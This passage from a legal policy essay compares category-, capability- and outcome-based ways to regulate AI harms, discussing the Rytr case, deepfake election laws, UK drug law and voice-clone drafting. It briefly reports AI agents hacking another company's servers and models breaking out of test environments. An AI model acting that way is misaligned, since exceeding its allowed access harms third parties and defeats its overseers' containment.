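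The Federal Trade Commission's action against Rytr raised a different problem of how much a system's capability proves. Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that generated customer reviews. A subscriber could enter a few words about a product and receive a detailed review describing experiences the subscriber had not entered. The FTC alleged in 2024 that some subscribers had generated thousands of reviews this way, and that Rytr had given them the means to deceive consumers. Rytr settled, and the final order barred it from offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose.

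Two of the five commissioners dissented. They objected that the complaint did not identify any false review that a customer had posted, and that a tool for drafting reviews has honest uses. A restaurant customer who writes poorly may want help describing a meal she really ate. Unlike the Minnesota legislature, Congress had never banned this kind of tool, so the agency had to rely on a general prohibition on unfair or deceptive practices.

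In December 2025, under new leadership, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr. It concluded that the complaint had not alleged a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The change was partly political, since the Trump administration had instructed the agency to review earlier AI cases. But the dissenters had been right about the evidence from the start. The Minnesota legislature had heard from people who had already been harmed by someone using a tool, while the FTC had mostly shown what Rytr's customers might do.

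## Laws defined by the harm done

A legislature can also prohibit the harm without mentioning the tool. An outcome-based rule on fake nudes, for instance, would apply to anyone who knowingly humiliates a person with a false sexual image, whether the tool was Grok, a paintbrush, or scissors and glue. Courts would not have to ask how much skill the tool took, and better software would not make the rule obsolete. American law already has broad rules of this kind. The hardest cases for them involve harm from political speech.

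### Verbs instead of nouns

In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) argue that nobody, experts included, has a decent definition of robots or AI, and that there may be no right one. California wanted to stop automated accounts from running covert influence campaigns, but it defined "bot" so broadly that a person with a smartphone might qualify. Federal vehicle safety standards presumed that only humans can drive, which could keep automated systems off the road even if they drive better than people.

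Casey and Lemley therefore recommend regulating behaviour instead of things, or "verbs, not nouns". Where a law must distinguish robots from people, they would let courts decide case by case using six functional criteria. They call this Turing's Razor, after the computer scientist Alan Turing, who proposed a test of a machine's behaviour instead of defining a thinking machine. If a law needs a fixed definition, they want regulators rather than legislators to write it and to treat it as temporary.

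The history of the autodialer supports letting an agency update a legal definition every few years. An agency with that power could have changed the 1991 definition to exclude smartphones and include newer systems that text people from stored lists.

Defining an offense by the act has limits, because a law that punishes someone still has to identify that person. When a Waymo made an illegal U-turn in San Bruno, police issued no ticket because there was no driver to cite. "Any person" is a much safer term in such a law than "candidate" because it is broader.

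Case-by-case decisions also suit civil law better than criminal law. They give little of the fair notice that Holmes wanted, because people can't know in advance how a judge will apply six criteria. Regulators can write definitions only if the legislature lets them, as the federal firearms agency found with bump stocks. British ministers have this power over AI services, but they expect to need until 2027 to use it.

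### General duties

Negligence is the oldest general duty of this kind, and it applies whether the careless person was using a horse, a crane or a chatbot. Air Canada had to compensate Jake Moffatt for its chatbot's wrong answer under an ordinary rule about careless statements, without any statute on chatbots.

Negligence also has exclusions, such as limits on claims for purely financial loss. It is a standard in Kaplow's sense, so a company learns only afterwards what reasonable care required. That uncertainty is greatest when a technology is new and has no customary precautions.

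The Federal Trade Commission also enforces a general duty, under a statute that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test applies regardless of the technology involved.

The FTC does not have to show that a model is a "product" or a "device", and it was able to investigate AI companies in 2026 without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and told the company that people at other AI firms had received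 similar demands.

The agency must still show that a practice injured consumers or that a claim misled them. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the direct victim was a business. The agency might therefore need to argue that the intrusion put customers' data at risk, or that OpenAI had misdescribed its safeguards to the public. Even this very broad statute excludes some categories of company, namely banks and, for most purposes, telephone companies acting as carriers. A company usually pays no fine for a first violation of the general ban.

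The FTC reversed its position on Rytr's review generator even though the wording of the statute had not changed, which shows how much a general duty depends on who enforces it. A harmful product can fall outside a precise definition, but such a definition would have given Rytr a better idea of what it could sell.

Several members of Congress want a general duty that applies specifically to AI. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn, would make developers and deployers liable for breaching a duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that combined a duty of care with a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*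 (2026). That draft would also override state AI laws. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

A duty to prevent foreseeable harm sounds much like existing negligence law, but a statute could make it certain that the duty exists. A hacked company would then no longer have to persuade a judge that a developer testing a model in its own laboratory owed outsiders a duty.

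### Liability for a model's unintended actions

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) introduces an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on November 19, 2026. The Act would require companies that build the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. It would also create an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and states could adopt stronger rules. Jacobs justified the bill partly by pointing to models that "break out of test environments" and hack other companies.

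A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The main obstacle in the Hugging Face case is that OpenAI apparently did not intend the break-in. Because the draft clause includes the word "unintended", the lack of intent would not protect the company. The victim would have to prove what the model did and the loss it caused.

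The clause's effect would depend mainly on whether a developer could avoid liability by proving that it took reasonable care. If it could not, the clause would create strict liability, and the best reason for that is the one courts give in cases about exploding bottles. If reasonable care were a defence, the victim would still have to argue about testing and containment, so the clause would offer less of an advantage over an ordinary negligence claim.

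An outcome-based clause would still leave arguments about the meaning of defined terms, though fewer words would be in dispute. If a customer retrained a model and then used it as an agent, a court would have to decide whether the original company was still its developer. Breaking into a third party's servers is plainly an "action against" that party. Inventing an embezzlement charge against a radio host is less clearly one, and even if it were, the constitutional rule on actual malice would still protect the developer against claims by public figures.

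The draft is a long way from becoming law. Nobody had formally introduced it by early December, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

### Likely harm to a candidate

Christopher Kohls makes political videos as Mr Reagan. In July 2024 he posted a parody campaign advertisement that used an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice to mock her candidacy. Elon Musk reposted it without the parody label. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, responded that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal", and signed two bills on election deepfakes that September.

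One of them, AB 2839, restricted "materially deceptive" content, meaning audio or visual media that someone had intentionally created or modified digitally so that a reasonable person would mistake it for an authentic record. Such content was unlawful if it showed a candidate or elected official doing or saying something they had not, and was "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. The law also covered fakes of election officials, voting machines, ballots and polling places if they were reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in the result. The government and anyone who received the content could sue.

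AB 2839 listed subjects, such as candidates and ballots, and specified digital media, but whether a fake was unlawful depended on its probable effect.

Kohls sued, and the satire site The Babylon Bee and a lawyer who posts political humour later joined the case. On August 29, 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled for them in *Kohls v. Bonta*, in an opinion by Judge John Mendez. He accepted that political deepfakes threaten elections and that the state had a compelling interest in regulating them. The state's examples included the New Hampshire robocalls. But the law restricted political speech because of its content, so California also had to show that no less restrictive law would work.

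Mendez held that the harm requirement discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that damaged a candidate but not fakes that flattered her. He also found the requirement too speculative. Defamation law compensates people whom a false statement has actually injured, and fraud requires that somebody relied on the lie or suffered a loss. AB 2839 required only that harm was reasonably likely, and the person suing didn't have to be the one harmed.

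Mendez also held that the harm requirement was unconstitutionally vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and repel everyone else, so whether it is likely to harm her prospects depends on who watches it. When Mendez asked the state's lawyer whether the law covered the Harris parody that had started the dispute, the lawyer took no position.

The exception for satire did not save the law. It protected a parody only if the creator added a notice that the media had been manipulated, in type so large that it would have filled the screen in many videos. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He also rejected the state's argument that Kohls had nothing to fear because nobody would mistake satire for an authentic record. Ordinary viewers had believed some of the plaintiffs' videos were real.

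Mendez suggested several narrower laws that might survive. California could prohibit false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could target demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote. Or it could let only candidates sue, and only if unprotected false speech had harmed them. He also thought the state had not shown why fact-checking and replies would fail, although its expert had testified that deepfakes spread too fast for governments to correct.

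The ruling comes from one trial judge, California has appealed, and the order bars the state from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs only. The ruling does not mean that every outcome-based speech law is unconstitutional, since defamation law is one and has lasted for centuries. Unlike AB 2839, which required only a predicted harm, defamation law generally requires claimants to connect the statement to an injury to themselves.

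If a law required actual harm, hardly anyone could prove that a particular video changed the result of an election, and any judgment would come after the election. A legislature that wants to act before election day has to either rely on predicted harm, which Mendez found too vague, or name specific false statements in advance, which will miss some fakes.

### AB 2655 and Minnesota's election law

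The second California law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates close to elections when users reported them. Mendez struck it down on August 5, 2025, before explaining why. The plaintiffs had argued that the law would chill political speech and that it treated platforms as publishers of their users' content, which Section 230 forbids (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). He relied on the second argument. Defining the harm more carefully would not have saved the law, because a state cannot override a federal immunity.

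Minnesota's election deepfake law remains in force, though no court has found it constitutional. The law makes it a crime to share a realistic deepfake of a candidate before an election, without the candidate's consent, in order to influence the result. It therefore requires a purpose, unlike AB 2839, which required a likely effect. In 2024 the legislature extended the law to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and disqualified candidates convicted under it from holding office.

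Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator. His lawyers describe the case in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024). In January 2025 a federal judge held that the law did not cover Kohls's videos, because he had labelled them as parody. Franson could sue, since she had shared Musk's repost, which had no label. But the judge refused to suspend the law for her, because she had waited to challenge it after voting for it in 2023.

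The Eighth Circuit agreed on February 9, 2026. It said a 16-month delay undercut any claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court later declined to rehear the case, and a similar challenge by X is pending.

If a court reaches the constitutional question, Minnesota will probably have to prove that replies and fact-checks are not enough, which California could not do. In its first attempt, Minnesota submitted a declaration from an expert witness, Jeff Hancock, who had concluded that they were insufficient. The declaration, which he had written with help from ChatGPT, cited an article that did not exist, and the judge excluded all of it.

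A law drafted with a definition based on a video's appearance can protect a satirist who posts the video with a label and still apply to a stranger who later forwards it without the label.

### Defining drugs by their effect

Drug law provides the best evidence on what happens when a country stops relying on a list. Britain's Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 controls named substances and families of substances. Chemists could alter a molecule slightly, and shops could sell the result as a "legal high" until the government added it to the list, a cycle that ministers called a game of cat and mouse.

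The Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 was meant to stop sellers from avoiding drug bans by switching to substances the law had not named. Since May 26, 2016, it has been an offence to produce, supply or import for human consumption any substance that can affect a person's "mental functioning or emotional state" by stimulating or depressing the central nervous system. The prosecution does not have to show that the drug is dangerous, because the Act applies regardless of potential for harm, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Have legislative changes curbed use of ‘legal highs’?* points out. Strictly, the definition is based on capability rather than harm, since a substance only has to be capable of the effect, but the Act is a rare large-scale test of defining banned drugs by their effects instead of their names.

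Taken literally, the definition would have banned the sale of alcohol and coffee. Parliament therefore still had to attach a list of exempt substances, including alcohol, nicotine, caffeine, food and medicines.

Sellers of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, tried to use that list by arguing that the gas was a medicinal product, but the Court of Appeal held that canisters made and sold for recreation were not. The court also rejected an argument that the gas was not psychoactive, according to the Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018). Trial courts reached the same result on synthetic cannabinoids, chemicals that imitate cannabis. The definition survived every type of challenge that the review identified, but it is more expensive to apply than a list of banned drugs. Prosecutors need a laboratory to match the sample to a reference substance, and for a new compound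 they may also need further tests and expert statements to prove that it affects the brain.

The Act largely ended open sales. Police forces reported that 31 specialist shops had closed and 332 retailers had stopped selling the drugs within six months. Police seldom used the Act's warning notices, and 25 of the 28 forces that answered a question about them had issued none. Police relied more on seizing the drugs and arresting people, with 492 arrests in the first six months. Use fell considerably among adults, especially those aged 16 to 24.

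Other results were worse. Street dealers replaced shops as the main source, although recreational users still bought from shops and websites. Use of the drugs in prisons continued or rose, and use among children under 16 did not change significantly. Related deaths fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland. Because the ban applied to the whole country at once, the Home Office had no comparison group and could not prove that the Act had caused any of these changes.

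The Home Office concluded in its review that the Act had achieved most of its main aims. The campaign group Transform's *Psychoactive substances act* (2018) describes the same review as an admission of "extensive failure". The two disagree mostly about which aims matter. The Act closed a gap that shopkeepers had been using openly, but did much less about people who were already willing to break the law. An effect-based AI law might similarly close nudify sites that advertise and take credit cards, but not stop people who run downloaded models in private.

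New substances also kept appearing. The review suggests that chemists still had a reason to avoid the 1971 list, which carries heavier penalties, and that they may have been designing drugs to evade other countries' laws. The British government kept expanding the 1971 list, adding a generation of synthetic cannabinoids in December 2016 and 29 more drugs the following June.

The two laws then interfered with each other. Under the 2016 Act, possessing a psychoactive substance is a crime only in prison, and the Act exempts any drug on the 1971 list. In December 2016 the government's advisers recommended temporary listing for several new drugs. A minister refused because temporary listing has no possession offence, so prisoners could have possessed the drugs legally. A legislature that combines a list with a general rule needs to check that listing something does not remove a protection the general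 rule gave.

### One rule in three drafts

Suppose a state wants to stop people from using cloned voices to deceive others by telephone. It could write the rule in any of these ways:

- Category: "A candidate or a candidate's agent must not make a telephone call that uses an AI-generated copy of another candidate's voice." A candidate is someone who has filed papers for the election.
- Capability: "Nobody may supply, or use for a telephone call, software that can copy a real person's voice without consent well enough to fool a reasonable listener."
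- Outcome: "Nobody may knowingly deceive a person on the telephone about who is speaking and so cause that person to lose money or a vote."

Five cases can test these laws. In three of them, the call tells voters that the election has moved to next week, and some voters stay home.

**An undeclared candidate.** A governor is running as a write-in and has filed no papers. A rival's campaign manager makes the call using a clone of the governor's voice.

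**An outside group.** The governor has filed her papers, but the caller is a group with no connection to any candidate.

**A labelled satire.** A rival candidate's call opens by announcing a parody. A clone of the governor then promises to abolish Mondays.

A company sells a general-purpose voice tool that narrates audiobooks and helps patients who are losing their speech. It asks customers for proof that each person whose voice they clone has agreed. A customer forges the proof and clones the governor's voice, and prosecutors want to charge the company.

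**A human mimic.** A rival's campaign hires an impressionist, who tells voters about the false date in the governor's voice without any software.

A good rule would cover the undeclared candidate, the outside group and the mimic, but not the satire or the company that took reasonable precautions.

| Case | Category draft | Capability draft | Outcome draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared candidate | Miss | Covered | Covered |
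| Outside group | Miss | Covered | Covered |
| Labelled satire | Overreach | Overreach | Left alone |
| General-purpose voice tool | Left alone | Overreach | Left alone |
| Human mimic | Miss | Miss | Covered |
| Total | 3 misses, 1 overreach | 1 miss, 2 overreaches | None |

The category draft doesn't cover the voice of an undeclared candidate, a call from an outside group, or a voice produced by a mimic. Each gap comes from a different noun in the rule. The capability draft covers any caller and any victim, but it treats an audiobook company like a fraudster. Adding a label doesn't change how the draft applies, because the software could fool people without one.

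The outcome draft's perfect score is misleading because the given facts include what a prosecutor would struggle to prove. She would have to find a voter who stayed home and show that the call was the reason. The three voters who sued over the Kramer calls all recognised the fake and voted anyway, so on that evidence the outcome draft would not have applied to Kramer.

The state could prohibit calls that are "likely" to keep someone from voting. That is easier to judge than whether a video harms a candidate's prospects, but the law would be open to some of the objections that defeated AB 2839. The state could instead prohibit calls intended to keep someone from voting. The prosecutor would then have to prove the caller's intent. Kramer's intent was disputed at his trial, and the jury acquitted him.

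The outcome draft can also overreach in cases outside the table. A detective would violate it by phoning a fraudster, posing as his next victim, and causing him to lose money. Like the drug law, the draft would need exemptions, which someone would have to identify.

If the voice company had ignored hundreds of complaints about forged consent, many people would want the law to apply to it. Only the capability draft would, because the outcome draft requires knowing deception, and a company that carelessly supplies a fraudster has not itself deceived anyone.

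Bills in Congress mix these approaches. One from Senators Amy Klobuchar and Shelley Moore Capito would prohibit using AI to impersonate any person with intent to defraud and require disclosure when AI imitates a human in calls or text messages, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). In Steptoe's summary, another bill, which Senator Tim Sheehy supports, covers impersonation by "computer-generated or technological means" with the same intent. Neither bill uses the word "candidate" or requires proof that a victim lost anything. But neither would cover the mimic, and a court might decide that a caller who wants to suppress votes, not take money, has no intent to defraud.

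### A mixed draft

A fourth draft could keep a list but loosen it with the words that worked for intimate images in Australia:

"A candidate, party or political group must not, without consent, make a telephone call in a voice that is, or appears to be, that of a person who is, or appears to be, a candidate."

The draft covers the undeclared candidate, because a governor asking for write-in votes appears to be a candidate. It also covers the mimic, because his voice appears to be hers. It does not cover the voice company, because the company has made no call.

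The outside group is covered only because the list of callers includes political groups. A freelance consultant acting for himself, as Kramer said he was, would still escape. "Appears to be" loosens the description of the victim and the voice but does not broaden the list of callers. The simplest fix is to replace that list with "any person".

Whether the rule covers the satire depends on whether the listener is supposed to judge the voice alone or the whole call. The voice alone appears to be the governor's, so a court could apply the rule despite the announcement at the start. The drafter can prevent this by basing the test on how the call would appear to a reasonable person who heard all of it, similar to the Take It Down Act's test for an image "as a whole". The rule would then exempt an obvious joke even without a label, but it would still cover a parody that fools reasonable people,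 and Mendez's ruling suggests that a court might object to that.

The draft also covers calls that do no harm, such as one in which a clone of the governor's voice wishes voters a happy new year. One of Mendez's suggestions was to limit it to calls that misstate when, where or how people can vote, which would give it a better chance of surviving a constitutional challenge. All three calls about the false date would still be unlawful, and prosecutors would not have to find a voter who had stayed home. But the draft would no longer cover a call in which a fake governor announces that she has dropped out of the race.

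If a grandmother sends bail money after hearing a clone of her grandson's voice on the phone, no version of the mixed draft would help her, because her grandson does not appear to be a candidate. The outcome draft would cover the call, and she could prove her loss with a bank statement.
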